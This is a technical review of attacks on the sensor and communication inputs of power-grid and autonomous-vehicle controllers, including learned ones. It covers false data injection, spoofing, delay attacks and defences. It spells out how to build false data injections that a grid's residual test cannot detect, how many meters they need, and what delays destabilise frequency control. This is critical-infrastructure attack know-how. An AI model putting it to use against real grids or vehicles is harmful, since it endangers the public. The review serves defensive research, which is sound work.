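# Spoofed sensors and delayed communications as threats to AI control of power grids and autonomous vehicles

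## How learned controllers in grids and vehicles depend on their inputs

Power grids and autonomous vehicles both run on feedback control. Instruments measure the system, a controller computes a response, equipment carries it out, and the instruments measure again. Engineers wrote most of these controllers as explicit rules. A learned controller instead gets some or all of its behaviour from training on data. Some developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to raise a numerical reward.

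A learned controller in a power grid or vehicle can respond only to the data it receives. If someone falsifies that data, or delays it until it is out of date, the controller may respond well to a situation that does not exist. Using a trained model makes the problem harder because its designers have no specification for how it should handle unusual inputs, and an attacker who knows the model can search for the inputs that cause the worst errors.

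### The loop in a power grid

Generation on a grid has to match consumption from moment to moment. The frequency rises above its nominal 50 or 60 Hz when there is too much generation and falls below it when there is too little. Meters in substations report voltages, power flows and switch positions every few seconds. Phasor measurement units, a newer kind of sensor, report the angles of voltages and currents many times a second, with a satellite timestamp on each reading. Software in a control centre then performs state estimation, computing the voltages and angles across the grid from many redundant and noisy measurements. A residual test flags any reading that disagrees too much with the estimate. This test usually catches broken meters, but carefully chosen false data can pass it. The control centre uses the estimated state to adjust generators, voltage equipment and sometimes the topology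 (which lines are connected to which).

Frequency control shows how directly a reading turns into an action. Siddique and Zafar (2025), in *An AI-Enabled Hybrid Cyber-Physical Framework for Adaptive Control in Smart Grids*, give the standard equation for a governor, the device that sets a generator's mechanical power. Once it has settled, the equation reduces to

power = set-point − (measured frequency − nominal frequency) / R

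where R is a fixed constant. With frequency and power written as fractions of their rated values, a common choice is R = 0.05. A reading that is 0.1 Hz too high on a 50 Hz grid then takes 4 per cent of the generator's rated power off the system, although nothing in the grid has changed. A slower, central layer, automatic generation control, moves the set-points of many generators in response to the frequency and to the flows on lines to neighbouring areas. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) recounts work in which corrupted measurements showed a surplus of generation in one area. The control cut generation there, the frequency sagged, and the system had to disconnect customers. No part of that chain involved a trained model.

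A learned model can forecast demand or wind, help with state estimation, or choose the control action itself. In Siddique and Zafar's reinforcement learning design, learned programs choose the action. Programs near the equipment act on local estimates while a central program in the cloud refines the overall strategy, and the outputs include generator set-points and load shedding. They tested the design in simulation on a standard 33-node distribution network, so it shows where reinforcement learning could be used but gives little evidence of where utilities have used it. A trained model can also check the data. *Unleashing the Power of Unlabeled Data* (2024) describes one that looks for falsified and delayed signals in automatic generation control. Any such signals it misses still reach the system that controls the generators.

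The risk from false inputs depends heavily on whether a model advises or acts. The energy management system in Siddique and Zafar's framework sends its decisions both to field devices and to operators. An operator, unlike a model that directly controls a generator, can check a recommendation against experience or a phone call from a substation. But the operator's screen may show the same false measurements that misled the model, and frequency control repeats every few seconds, too fast for anyone to review each step.

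### The loop in a vehicle

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and based their analysis on a modular architecture that they assume all three share. Perception detects objects using cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Localisation estimates the vehicle's position using GNSS (satellite navigation systems such as GPS and Galileo), usually together with motion sensors and a detailed map. Tracking follows each detected object from frame to frame, prediction extrapolates where it will go, and planning chooses a path for the vehicle. A controller turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

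Trained models are hardest to avoid in perception, because nobody has managed to write explicit rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image. Developers also use them for prediction and planning, but often use conventional methods for the last step. Alternatively, they can train a single end-to-end network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude end-to-end designs from their review, and their account of how errors pass between modules may not apply to these designs, which have no separate modules.

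Vehicles also have some systems that advise and others that act. A blind-spot monitor warns the driver, whereas automatic emergency braking stops the car, and both can depend on the same radar.

Most self-driving cars use sensor fusion, which merges data from several sensors into one estimate of the vehicle's surroundings or position. The simplest form is a weighted average that gives more weight to the sensor the designer expects to be more accurate. If satellite positioning has a weight of 0.8 and matching LiDAR data to a map has a weight of 0.2, a false satellite position 5 metres to the left moves the combined estimate 4 metres to the left. With the weights reversed, the estimate moves 1 metre. Practical systems also discard readings that differ greatly from the rest, so fusion tends to stop crude attacks, but it offers much less protection against an attack on the source that the system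 relies on most.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues put conditions such as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion" on the links in their diagrams of error propagation. Their worked example is a phantom vehicle planted in the LiDAR data. To make the car brake hard at once, the phantom has to appear within about 5 metres, which is difficult to achieve against modern sensors. A phantom at medium range can also cause hard braking if it persists over many frames and appears to move. The tracker then accepts it as an object, the predictor extends its path into the car's own, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision. The later modules can therefore amplify an error as well as filter it. Two experts built each diagram by hand and reconciled their versions, so the diagrams record informed judgement about which routes are feasible, not measurements of how often an attack succeeds.

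### A model of the corrupted input

Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, writes a delayed observation as the state of the system some steps earlier. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, write a falsified measurement as the true one plus a term of the attacker's choosing, and set ordinary network delay aside. Put together, the two descriptions give what a controller receives at time t:

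o(t) = s(t − d) + n(t) + a(t)

Here s is the true value of whatever the sensors measure, d is the latency (the time between a measurement and its use, whatever the cause), n is noise, and a is the attacker's term. If a packet goes missing, systems commonly reuse the last value, so that o(t) = o(t − 1).

The controller chooses its action from the observation o(t), but the action's effect depends on the system's true state s(t). If a car travels at 30 metres per second and its observations arrive 0.2 seconds late, the car has moved 6 metres by the time the controller receives them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, based their theory of attacks on learned controllers on this difference between observed and true state. In their theory, the attacker changes only what the controller observes. They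 give the example of a car that steers by a wrong GPS position and hits a wall.

The model separates the attacks that the rest of the literature deals with:

- **Sensor spoofing** makes a sensor report something false by sending it a counterfeit physical signal, such as a laser pulse or an imitation satellite broadcast. The term a(t) is already in the reading when it leaves the sensor, so encrypting the network does not help.
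- **False data injection** adds a(t) afterwards, on a device or in the network. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) models it as an added term in the frequency, voltage and phasor measurements that grid controllers use.
- **A delay attack** leaves a(t) at zero and increases d. Every value was true when the sensor took it, which is why a check on the origin and integrity of a message finds nothing wrong. A trustworthy time stamp can expose the delay.

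Delays can affect commands as well as measurements. In the delay attack defined in *Unleashing the Power of Unlabeled Data*, a command sent in one time slot reaches the generator some slots later. This makes little difference to the controller's decisions. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), the delays in observing, computing and executing add up, and only the total matters. That holds for a loop with one overall delay, but a vehicle that fuses a fresh camera image with a stale radar return has a different problem, because it treats measurements from two different moments as one scene.

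Some attacks fit more than one category. Teixeira and colleagues treat blocked data as a special case of false data, in which a(t) equals the difference between the last value received and the current one. In a replay attack, the intruder records genuine readings and later substitutes them for live ones. The values are old, as in a delay attack, but the intruder has to overwrite data to insert them. A phasor measurement unit computes angles against its satellite clock, so a false time signal that shifts the clock by one millisecond turns the reported angle by 18 degrees on a 50 Hz grid. Papers also classify these attacks differently. *False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids* (2023) counts replay, delay and time-synchronisation attacks as kinds of false data injection, whereas *Security Assessment and Impact Analysis of Cyberattacks in Integrated T&D Power Systems* (2021) treats modified,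 blocked and delayed data as separate categories.

Latency causes particular trouble for reinforcement learning. The usual algorithms assume that the current input and action determine what is likely to happen next. This assumption fails when observations are delayed. Two vehicles may receive the same observation when one has already begun to brake and the other has not, so the right action differs. Alves Neto describes the most direct fix, which is to give the controller its recent observations and actions as additional inputs, though this makes the learning problem larger. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses the messier case of observations that arrive out of order. Even without an attacker, a controller trained on data that arrives instantly and in order may receive late or disordered data in service. Long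 enough delays can make a control loop unstable, whether or not its controller is learned.

### Adversarial perturbation

An attacker can cause a large error in a trained model by making a small, deliberately chosen change to its input, called an adversarial perturbation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the discovery of an effective general method for finding such changes to 2013, when two research groups independently used optimisation to do so.

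A simplified model shows why small changes can be enough. In it, a function adds up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1. Random errors of size e in every input largely cancel and shift the total by about 100e. An attacker who knows the signs can push every input in the harmful direction and shift the total by 10,000e, a hundred times as much, without changing any input by more than e. Neural networks are more complicated, but close to any given input many of them behave roughly like such a sum. The attacker calculates how the output responds to each input and moves all of them slightly in the worst direction. Tests with random noise are therefore weak evidence of how a network will respond to an attack, which is the main reason to treat attack and malfunction separately.

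A controller that is optimal when its observations are true can do worse than a random one when an adversary alters them. In a three-state toy problem constructed by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the optimal controller then receives no reward, while a controller that acts at random is unaffected and still receives some. They also prove that the loss under the worst permitted perturbation cannot exceed a constant times the largest shift in the controller's action probabilities. The result motivates their training method, because it implies that a controller that reacts smoothly to its inputs has less to lose, but it is a weak guarantee. If each step counts for 99 per cent of the one before, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, whereas the most that any controller could lose is 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the probabilities shift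 by about one per cent or less.

Perturbations face further constraints in the physical world. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with stickers, but NIST explains that a physical perturbation has to survive changes of distance, angle and light. In a grid, physical laws tie voltages and power flows together. *Threat Landscape for Smart Grid Systems* (2021) distinguishes injected data that respect those laws, at least to some extent, from data that do not. A perturbation computed only to fool a neural network may well violate those laws and fail an ordinary plausibility check.

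### What an attacker must have

Attacks differ considerably in the access and knowledge they require. In *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security*, Zografopoulos, Ospina and colleagues (2021) distinguish attackers who physically possess a device from those who work through proximity or a network connection, and grade attackers' knowledge as full, partial or none. Teixeira and colleagues divide network access into the ability to read data and the ability to disrupt it.

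| Attack | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor spoofing | Proximity to the sensor, or a signal that reaches it; no network access | How the sensor works; for a precise effect, how the system processes the reading |
| False data injection | Ability to alter data on a device or link | Little for crude disruption; a model of the grid to stay hidden |
| Delay attack | Control over a link or relay that carries the data | No model of the plant or the controller |
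| Blocking | Ability to flood or cut a link | None of the model |
| Replay | Ability to read data and later overwrite them | None if the attacker covers all channels; otherwise some model of the system |
| Adversarial perturbation | Any route by which the input can be changed | The trained model, a similar substitute, or the chance to query it |

A delay attack requires the least understanding, because someone who controls a communication link can hold back an encrypted message without being able to read it. Injecting false data undetected requires much more. Zografopoulos and colleagues object that published work often assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge of the grid, whereas real attackers face a dispersed system, restricted access and errors in the data they collect. The objection is valid but weaker than it may seem. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (2024)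 describes "blind" injection by attackers without full knowledge of the system, and *Threat Landscape for Smart Grid Systems* reports that some attacks on load data work with only part of the grid's topology.

An attacker's knowledge of a trained model is also a matter of degree. An attacker can build a substitute model, compute a perturbation that fools it, and try the same perturbation on the target. Such perturbations often transfer between image classifiers. The attacker can also query the target itself, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure comes from classifiers that anyone can query. Outsiders can't query a controller in a substation, but anyone who can buy a car can experiment with its perception software.

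## Theory of false measurements: which ones a grid's checks cannot detect

The residual test checks whether redundant measurements agree. An attacker who changes several meter readings together can keep them in agreement, and the state estimation equations determine exactly which changes will do this.

### State estimation and the residual test

The simplest form of state estimation uses a linear model of the grid, which engineers call the DC model. It assumes that voltages stay at their nominal size, that lines lose no energy and that angle differences are small. The power on a line is then proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, and the meter readings satisfy

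z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown angles, and e contains the meters' errors. The matrix H holds fixed numbers that follow from the grid's topology and the electrical properties of its lines. Because m is larger than n, no choice of angles will usually fit every reading exactly. The estimator takes the best fit by weighted least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The weights in W give accurate meters more influence. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the part of the measurements that the fit does not explain. The residual test raises an alarm when the length of the residual exceeds a threshold τ. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms.

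Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, asked what happens when an attacker adds a vector a to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWa. If the attacker chooses a = Hc, where c is any list of n numbers, the added term equals c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by c but the residual has not changed, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too.

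Adjusting the threshold does not help detect the attack, because the altered readings are exactly what working meters would have sent, with the same small errors, if the grid had been in state x + c. No check that uses only H and a single set of readings can detect the change. A longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), points out that power engineers had already developed methods for bad measurements that reinforce one another, but those methods also begin with the residual test.

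### A three-bus example

A bus is a node of the grid, where lines, generators and consumers connect. In a simple example, a line joins each pair of three buses, and each line has a reactance of 1. Reactance limits how much power flows through a line for a given difference in voltage angle between its ends. Bus 1 generates 0.30 units of power, bus 3 consumes 0.30, and bus 2 does neither. The true flows are P12 = 0.10, P13 = 0.20 and P23 = 0.10. With the angle at bus 1 set to zero, the angles at buses 2 and 3 are −0.10 and −0.20.

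Three readings determine two unknown angles, so one reading is redundant, and the residual test reduces to checking whether P12 + P23 = P13. If each meter has a typical error of 0.01 and the operator accepts false alarms 1 per cent of the time, the alarm sounds when the length of the residual exceeds about 0.026.

| Readings | P12 | P13 | P23 | P12 + P23 − P13 | Length of residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
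| True values | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| P13 raised alone | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.058 | Alarm |
| P13 and P23 raised together | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

The successful attack moves the estimated angle at bus 3 from −0.20 to −0.30 and leaves the estimate at bus 2 unchanged, so c = (0, −0.10). Bus 3 now appears to consume 0.50 units instead of 0.30, and any controller that works from the estimate, trained or not, will respond to 0.20 units of demand that do not exist.

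Even when the attack fails, the operator cannot tell which meter is false, because least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly and each of the three readings differs from its estimated value by 0.033. One redundant reading is enough to detect a single false meter but not to identify it.

Grids usually also measure the power entering or leaving each bus. If all three buses had such meters, the attacker would have to falsify those readings too, making five meters instead of two.

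### What the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct a hidden attack, whichever meters those are. In the three-bus example, any two meters are enough. In the largest of their standard test grids, which has 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker needs more than 822 meters for this guarantee to hold. An attacker who controls the right meters needs far fewer, and in simulations on five test grids with 9 to 300 buses, Liu and colleagues found hidden attacks that used only four meters each.

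The number stays at four because each bus connects to only a few others, so most entries of H are zero. A bus at the end of a single line affects just four readings: the power at that bus and at its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line. Causing a specific error in one chosen angle took more meters, typically about 10, and causing specific errors in ten angles of the 300-bus grid took between 55 and 140. For an attacker who could not choose the meters and had a random 30 per cent of them, the chance of finding any hidden attack was about 60 per cent on the 300-bus grid and 10 per cent on the 118-bus grid. Many real meters stand in guarded substations, so an attacker may not be able to reach the four needed.

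The same algebra shows which meters to protect. If an attacker cannot alter certain readings, Hc has to be zero at those meters. When the protected meters alone determine the whole state, only c = 0 satisfies this, and no hidden attack exists. That takes at least n meters, which is two of the three in the example and roughly 300 of the 1,122 in the large test grid. The protection has to cover the whole path from the physical quantity to the control centre, including the satellite time that phasor measurement units use.

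The attacker also has to know the matrix H. This is a strong requirement, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the grid's configuration changes with maintenance and faults, and normally only the control centre has the current version. An error in the attacker's copy affects the residual, but it triggers an alarm only if the effect is large compared with the meters' ordinary errors. The 2011 paper shows that where the available meters allow no exact attack a = Hc, an attacker can exploit this tolerance and still cause a limited error by keeping the residual just below the threshold.

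The linear model is also an approximation. The full alternating-current equations replace Hx with a nonlinear function h(x) that includes voltage magnitudes, losses and reactive power. Hidden attacks are still possible in principle, because if the attacker adds a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), the state x̂ + c fits the false readings as well as x̂ fitted the true ones. But this formula depends on x̂, so the attacker must know the grid's current state as well as its layout.

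An attack computed from the linear model will not satisfy the full equations exactly. Liu and colleagues expect such attacks to have limited effect on large grids, where the linear model becomes inaccurate. For small attacks the discrepancy may be slight. If the flows in the three-bus example depend on the sine of the angle difference, as they do on a line without losses, adding 0.10 to P13 and P23 leaves a discrepancy of about 0.002, well within the meters' error. Adding five times as much, 0.50, makes the discrepancy eleven times as large, 0.022, which is still too small to set off the alarm. Liu and colleagues also cite later work by Sandberg and colleagues, who used the full model to design an attack that falsifies one chosen flow and requires less knowledge of the grid than Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks.

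### How many false sensors an estimator can correct

Recovering the true state despite false data is more useful than only detecting the false data. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when this is possible for a linear system with p sensors, of which an attacker controls up to q. The false values can be arbitrarily large, but the attacker is assumed to control the same sensors throughout.

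Fawzi and colleagues compare two possible states of the system. If the readings from these states differ at no more than 2q sensors, an attacker can falsify half of those sensors and produce readings that fit both states equally well, each with at most q false sensors, so no algorithm can tell which state is real. An algorithm can therefore recover the true state despite q false sensors only if every pair of states produces different readings at more than 2q sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that this condition is also sufficient. They count differences over several time steps because two states that produce the same reading at a sensor at one moment may produce different readings there later.

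Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, express the condition as a redundancy requirement. If an attacker controls q sensors, the sensors left after removing any 2q must still determine the state. When the attacker controls half the sensors, removing 2q leaves none, so the state can be recovered only if the attacker controls fewer than half. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems allow recovery up to this limit, meaning that a system with randomly chosen coefficients does so with probability one.

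A power grid's coefficients are not random, and the four-meter attacks found by Liu and colleagues mean that some pairs of states differ at only four meters. To guarantee correcting q false meters, every pair of states must differ at more than 2q meters. An estimator that uses measurements from only one moment can therefore guarantee correcting at most one false meter in the 300-bus grid, although the upper limit for 1,122 meters is 560. Using measurements from several moments can help, but how much depends on the grid.

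Fawzi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated 14-bus grid with 35 sensors, where at most 17 false sensors can be corrected. They ran 200 simulations for each number of attacked sensors. The method recovered the exact state every time with up to four false sensors, and in more than 90 per cent of runs with up to twelve. They exempted one sensor from attack, which measured a generator's rotor angle, because the state cannot be determined without it. If an attacker could reach that sensor, no method could guarantee recovery from even one false reading. They also chose the attacked sensors at random, whereas a real attacker would look for the worst combination.

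The condition guarantees exact recovery only when the meters have no ordinary errors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) uses the same kind of redundancy to detect attacks on noisy systems. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the grid grows. Fawzi and colleagues therefore minimise the total size of the discrepancies instead of counting the sensors that have them. This is quick to compute but can fail in cases where the exact method would succeed.

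These limits apply to controllers as well as estimators. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if any feedback rule can bring a linear system back to rest quickly enough despite attacks on any q sensors, then an estimator can also recover the state despite those attacks. The rule can be any function of past measurements, including a trained network. Training a controller on corrupted data may improve its behaviour in common cases, but it cannot make up for a lack of redundancy in the sensors.

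### Dynamic watermarking

Dynamic watermarking relies on how the grid responds over time. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and then looks for the effect of that signal in the measurements. Take a single measured quantity y that follows

y(t + 1) = αy(t) + β[u(t) + w(t)] + n(t)

where u is the ordinary command, w is the watermark, n is unpredictable disturbance, and α and β are known constants. The controller subtracts everything it could have predicted without the watermark, αy(t) + βu(t), and multiplies the remainder by w(t). With genuine measurements, the average of this product settles at β times the variance of w. With recorded or invented measurements it settles at zero, because they contain no trace of the current watermark.

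The test is slow if the watermark is weak. If β is 1 and the watermark is a tenth as large as the disturbances, separating the two averages by three standard errors takes roughly 900 samples, or an hour at one sample every four seconds. A stronger watermark shortens the test but makes generators move more.

The method works well against replay, which a residual test cannot detect if the attacker replaces every reading with a consistent old set. But it fails if the attacker can read the commands, since anyone who knows u + w can simulate the correct response. It is also weaker against an attacker who adds a false offset to the live measurements, because they still contain the response to the watermark. The controller can look for the offset in the remainder, where an offset c(t) contributes c(t + 1) − αc(t). But if the measured quantity changes slowly, α is close to 1, and a slowly growing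 offset contributes very little.

### Moving target defence

Since a hidden attack depends on H, an operator can try to change H faster than the attacker can learn it. One way is to adjust the reactance of certain lines or change which lines are connected, so that an attack computed from the old values no longer matches the new H.

In the three-bus example, detection depends on which line the operator changes and by how much. If the operator raises the reactance of the line from bus 1 to bus 3 by 20 per cent, the check becomes P12 + P23 = 1.2 × P13. An attacker who still adds 0.10 to P13 and P23 raises the left side by 0.10 and the right side by 0.12. The residual then has a length of 0.011, well below the alarm threshold of 0.026. The operator would have to raise the reactance by about 55 per cent to reach the threshold. Changing the line from bus 1 to bus 2 would not reveal this attack,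 because the false increases would still cancel out. Large changes are also costly, since they redirect power that the operator had routed for economic reasons.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that changes the labels on the measurements rather than the lines. A data concentrator, which collects readings from phasor measurement units, shuffles the sensors' identities before sending the readings on, and the control centre restores them. An attacker who tries to alter one sensor therefore alters another. If the labels of P12 and P13 were exchanged in the three-bus example, the attack would raise P12 and P23 instead, and the check would fail by 0.20. Exchanging P12 and P23 would not expose the attack, because raising P12 and P13 by the same amount also passes the check.

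The control centre can restore the labels in two ways. If it shares a secret random seed with the concentrator, it can reverse the shuffle in about 2 milliseconds, but an attacker who steals the seed can do the same. It can also use a trained model to predict the readings and match them to the values that arrive, which needs no secret but takes about 90 milliseconds. Every three seconds, a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how many to restore by each method. Its reward rises with the detection rate and falls with cost, delay and the share of false values that reach their intended sensors.

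Haider and colleagues trained the program on 1,000 simulated attacks and prepared another 500 for evaluation. They then tested it against a second program that learned to attack it. This attacker could see the state of the grid, the share of sensors that the defence had just shuffled and the split between the two recovery methods, but not the new labels. They trained the attacker, retrained the defence against it, then trained the attacker again. In the table, "stealthy" means that a false value reached its intended sensor and escaped detection. The last two columns give the error in the recovered measurements at the points the attacker targeted.

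| Test grid | Stealthy, fixed attacks | Stealthy, learning attacker | Detected, fixed attacks | Detected, learning attacker | Error, fixed attacks | Error, learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2% | 2.6% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 57 buses | 2.9% | 1.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118 buses | 1.7% | 1.1% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

The defence withstood the learning attacker when judged only by stealth, but the recovered measurements became much less accurate. Haider and colleagues put the largest increase in error at 2.6 times, but their results for the 118-bus grid show a fourfold increase. A false value that ends up on the wrong sensor no longer counts as stealthy, but it can still distort the estimate.

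The results are also less impressive than they first appear, because the ordinary checks on the 14-bus grid already flagged 69 per cent of the falsified sensors without shuffling. A linear residual test would have flagged none under exact attacks of the form a = Hc, so the simulated attacks were easier to detect than the theoretical worst case. The shuffling also takes place at the concentrator, so a value falsified before it gets there would pass through the shuffle and return to the intended sensor, even though the paper's threat model includes attacks on that part of the network.

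If an attacker steals the seed, a small amount of shuffling can be worse than none. On the 14-bus grid, shuffling 20 per cent of the sensors raised the share of stealthy attacks from 31 to 46 per cent when the seed was stolen. Haider and colleagues expect the mixed recovery method to limit this damage but leave testing this to future work.

A further hardware-in-the-loop test of the system connected a simulated 118-bus grid to one physical phasor measurement unit and 18 virtual ones. The defence neutralised 290 of 342 attacked data frames, or 85 per cent. Shuffling took 18 milliseconds on average, fast enough for the three-second cycle. The test showed that the method can run in real time, but it used a prepared attack rather than the learning attacker.

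### Learned detectors

A trained detector cannot identify a perfect attack from one set of readings, since those readings describe a possible state of the grid. It can only judge whether that state is likely. In the three-bus example, a jump in demand at bus 3 from 0.30 to 0.50 within seconds would look suspicious, but the same rise spread over a morning might not. Trained detectors therefore depend on past readings and patterns of demand, and they work best against attacks that change the readings quickly.

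*An Extended False Data Injection Attack Via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ran and Ma, 2025) treats detection as a series of decisions. Its detector is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the detector receives features from an estimator that predicts the grid's next state from the previous one, then decides whether to declare an attack. The reward penalises both false alarms and late detection, and an adjustable factor sets their relative weight. Ran and Ma tested the detector in simulation on standard grids of 14, 30, 39 and 118 buses.

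This attack must meet more conditions than a simple hidden one. It enlarges a vector Hc while keeping the total in the form that leaves the residual unchanged. The apparent demand must also stay within its normal range, and the enlargement must not change a neural detector's output. Ran and Ma report that their own detector could handle both the original and the enlarged attacks, but say it does not yet deal with missing measurements.

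The attack accounts for a detector, but that is different from testing the new detector against an attacker who keeps learning from its responses. Ran and Ma do not list such a test among their contributions, whereas Haider and colleagues ran one against their defence. An attacker who can query or copy the detector could search for a shift c that it classifies as normal. Keeping a = Hc narrows that search, but on a 118-bus grid it still leaves 117 angles to vary.

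## Theory of delay: how late measurements make a controller unstable

If an attacker delays all of a grid's readings by the same amount, the readings still agree with one another and pass the residual test. The delay does harm through feedback, because a controller keeps correcting an error until its measurements show the error has gone. When those measurements arrive late, the correction continues too long and creates a new error in the opposite direction, which the controller also corrects too late. Whether these swings die out or grow depends on how long the delay is and how strongly the controller reacts.

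### The simplest delayed loop

The simplest example is a loop in which the controller pushes an error x back towards zero at a rate proportional to the last value it received:

x'(t) = −k x(t − d)

Here x' is the rate at which the error changes, d is the latency, and k is the gain, the strength of the correction per unit of error. Without latency, the error shrinks smoothly for any positive k.

Suppose that k is 2 per second, d is 1 second, and the error has been 1 for some time when the controller starts. For the first second every reading shows an error of 1, so the controller lowers the error at a constant rate of 2 per second. The error reaches zero after half a second, but the controller keeps lowering it, to −1 by the end of the second. The error then falls to −1.5 before rising to about 2.1, even though every reading was genuine.

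At the boundary between shrinking and growing swings, the error oscillates at a constant size. Substituting such an oscillation, x = e^(iωt), into the equation gives

iω = −k e^(−iωd)

The two sides have the same size only if ω = k, and the same direction only if e^(−ikd) = −i, which first happens at kd = π/2. The loop is therefore stable when kd is below π/2, and its delay margin, the longest latency it tolerates, is π/(2k). *A Delayed Generalized Lotka--Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) proves the same threshold for a general gain. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) adds a lower threshold for a gain of 1, which becomes kd = 1/e for other gains. Up to that threshold, an error that starts at a constant value returns to zero without overshooting. Between the two thresholds it overshoots, but the swings die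 out.

| Gain k | No overshoot up to | Delay margin | Period of the swings at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per second | 0.184 s | 0.785 s | 3.14 s |
| 5 per second | 0.074 s | 0.314 s | 1.26 s |

When its data is fresh, the faster controller removes errors two and a half times as quickly as the slower one, but it tolerates only two fifths as much delay. An added delay of half a second would make the faster controller unstable, while the slower one would overshoot and recover. In reinforcement learning, a simulator that delivers data instantly can reward fast corrections without showing that they reduce the controller's tolerance for delay.

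### The general rule

Most loops also contain equipment that responds gradually, such as turbines and valves. To find their delay margin, engineers consider what happens to a sine wave that travels once around the loop. At one frequency, the gain crossover frequency, the wave comes back at its original size. The phase margin is the additional lag, expressed as an angle, that would make the returning wave reinforce the original instead of opposing it. A latency of d seconds adds a lag of ωd radians at frequency ω, so for a loop with one crossover

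delay margin = phase margin / gain crossover frequency

with the phase margin in radians and the frequency in radians per second. In the simple loop above, the phase margin is π/2 and the crossover frequency is k, which gives π/(2k) again.

The course notes *Delay and delay margin* analyze a loop with a phase margin of about 100 degrees and a crossover at 0.5 radians per second. Its delay margin, the longest delay it can tolerate before becoming unstable, is 3.49 seconds. Multiplying the gain by ten moves the crossover to 5 radians per second and reduces the phase margin to about 85 degrees, which cuts the delay margin to 0.296 seconds.

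If waves of every frequency come back around a loop smaller than they started, the loop has no crossover, and no delay can make it unstable. If a loop has several crossovers, a longer delay can be safer than a shorter one. A delay made the power system model in *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* (2025) unstable, but the model became stable again when the delay rose to 1 second.

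How much delay a controller can tolerate depends on its design as well as its speed. *Primary frequency regulation with load-side participation* (2016) simulates electrical loads that adjust their own consumption when the frequency changes. A delay of 0.05 seconds made the simplest version unstable, but a version whose loads responded through additional internal dynamics remained stable.

### Delay attacks on frequency control

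Automatic generation control is a natural target because its signals travel long distances. The control centre combines deviations in frequency and power exchange into one number, the area control error, and sends it to power plants every two to four seconds. Each plant adds up the errors over time, multiplies the total by a gain and adjusts its generator accordingly.

Sargolzaei, Yen and Abdelghani (2014), in *Delayed inputs attack on load frequency control in smart grid*, introduced the "time-delay-switch attack". They modelled frequency control as a system in which delays can switch on and off, and showed by analysis and simulation that an attacker could use these delays to destabilise a grid. Victorio, Sargolzaei and Khalghani (2021), who proposed a defence in *A Secure Control Design for Networked Control Systems with Linear Dynamics*, simulated two connected areas and delayed all the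 measurements from both. With a delay of 0.19 seconds, oscillations began to grow slowly after about 30 seconds, and with 0.20 seconds they grew rapidly.

In *Assessing and Mitigating Impact of Time Delay Attack*, Lou, Tran and colleagues simulated a grid with 37 buses and three areas, and delayed only the area control error. They tested 7,900 combinations of delay and total load and found that a heavily loaded grid tolerates less delay. *Impact of DER Communication Delay in AGC* (2021) examines a 39-bus grid in which 760 small generators help control frequency and supply a fifth of the load at each bus they serve.

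| Model | Signal delayed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Victorio and colleagues, two areas | All measurements | Unstable from 0.19 s |
| Lou and colleagues, 37 buses, 600 MW load | Area control error | Stable up to 6 s |
| Lou and colleagues, 37 buses, 1,000 MW load | Area control error | Stable up to 2 s |
| *Impact of DER Communication Delay in AGC*, 39 buses | Commands to small generators | Stable at 3 s, unstable at 4 s |

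The difference between a fifth of a second and several seconds is probably due more to the controllers than to the grids. Victorio and colleagues used a controller that responds continuously to every measurement, including turbine positions, while the plants in the 37-bus model respond gradually to a signal that arrives every four seconds. The figures therefore apply to particular designs, not to power grids in general. They are also approximate. Lou and colleagues simulated time in steps of one second, and for a load of 795 MW they report a limit of 2 seconds in one place and 3 in another.

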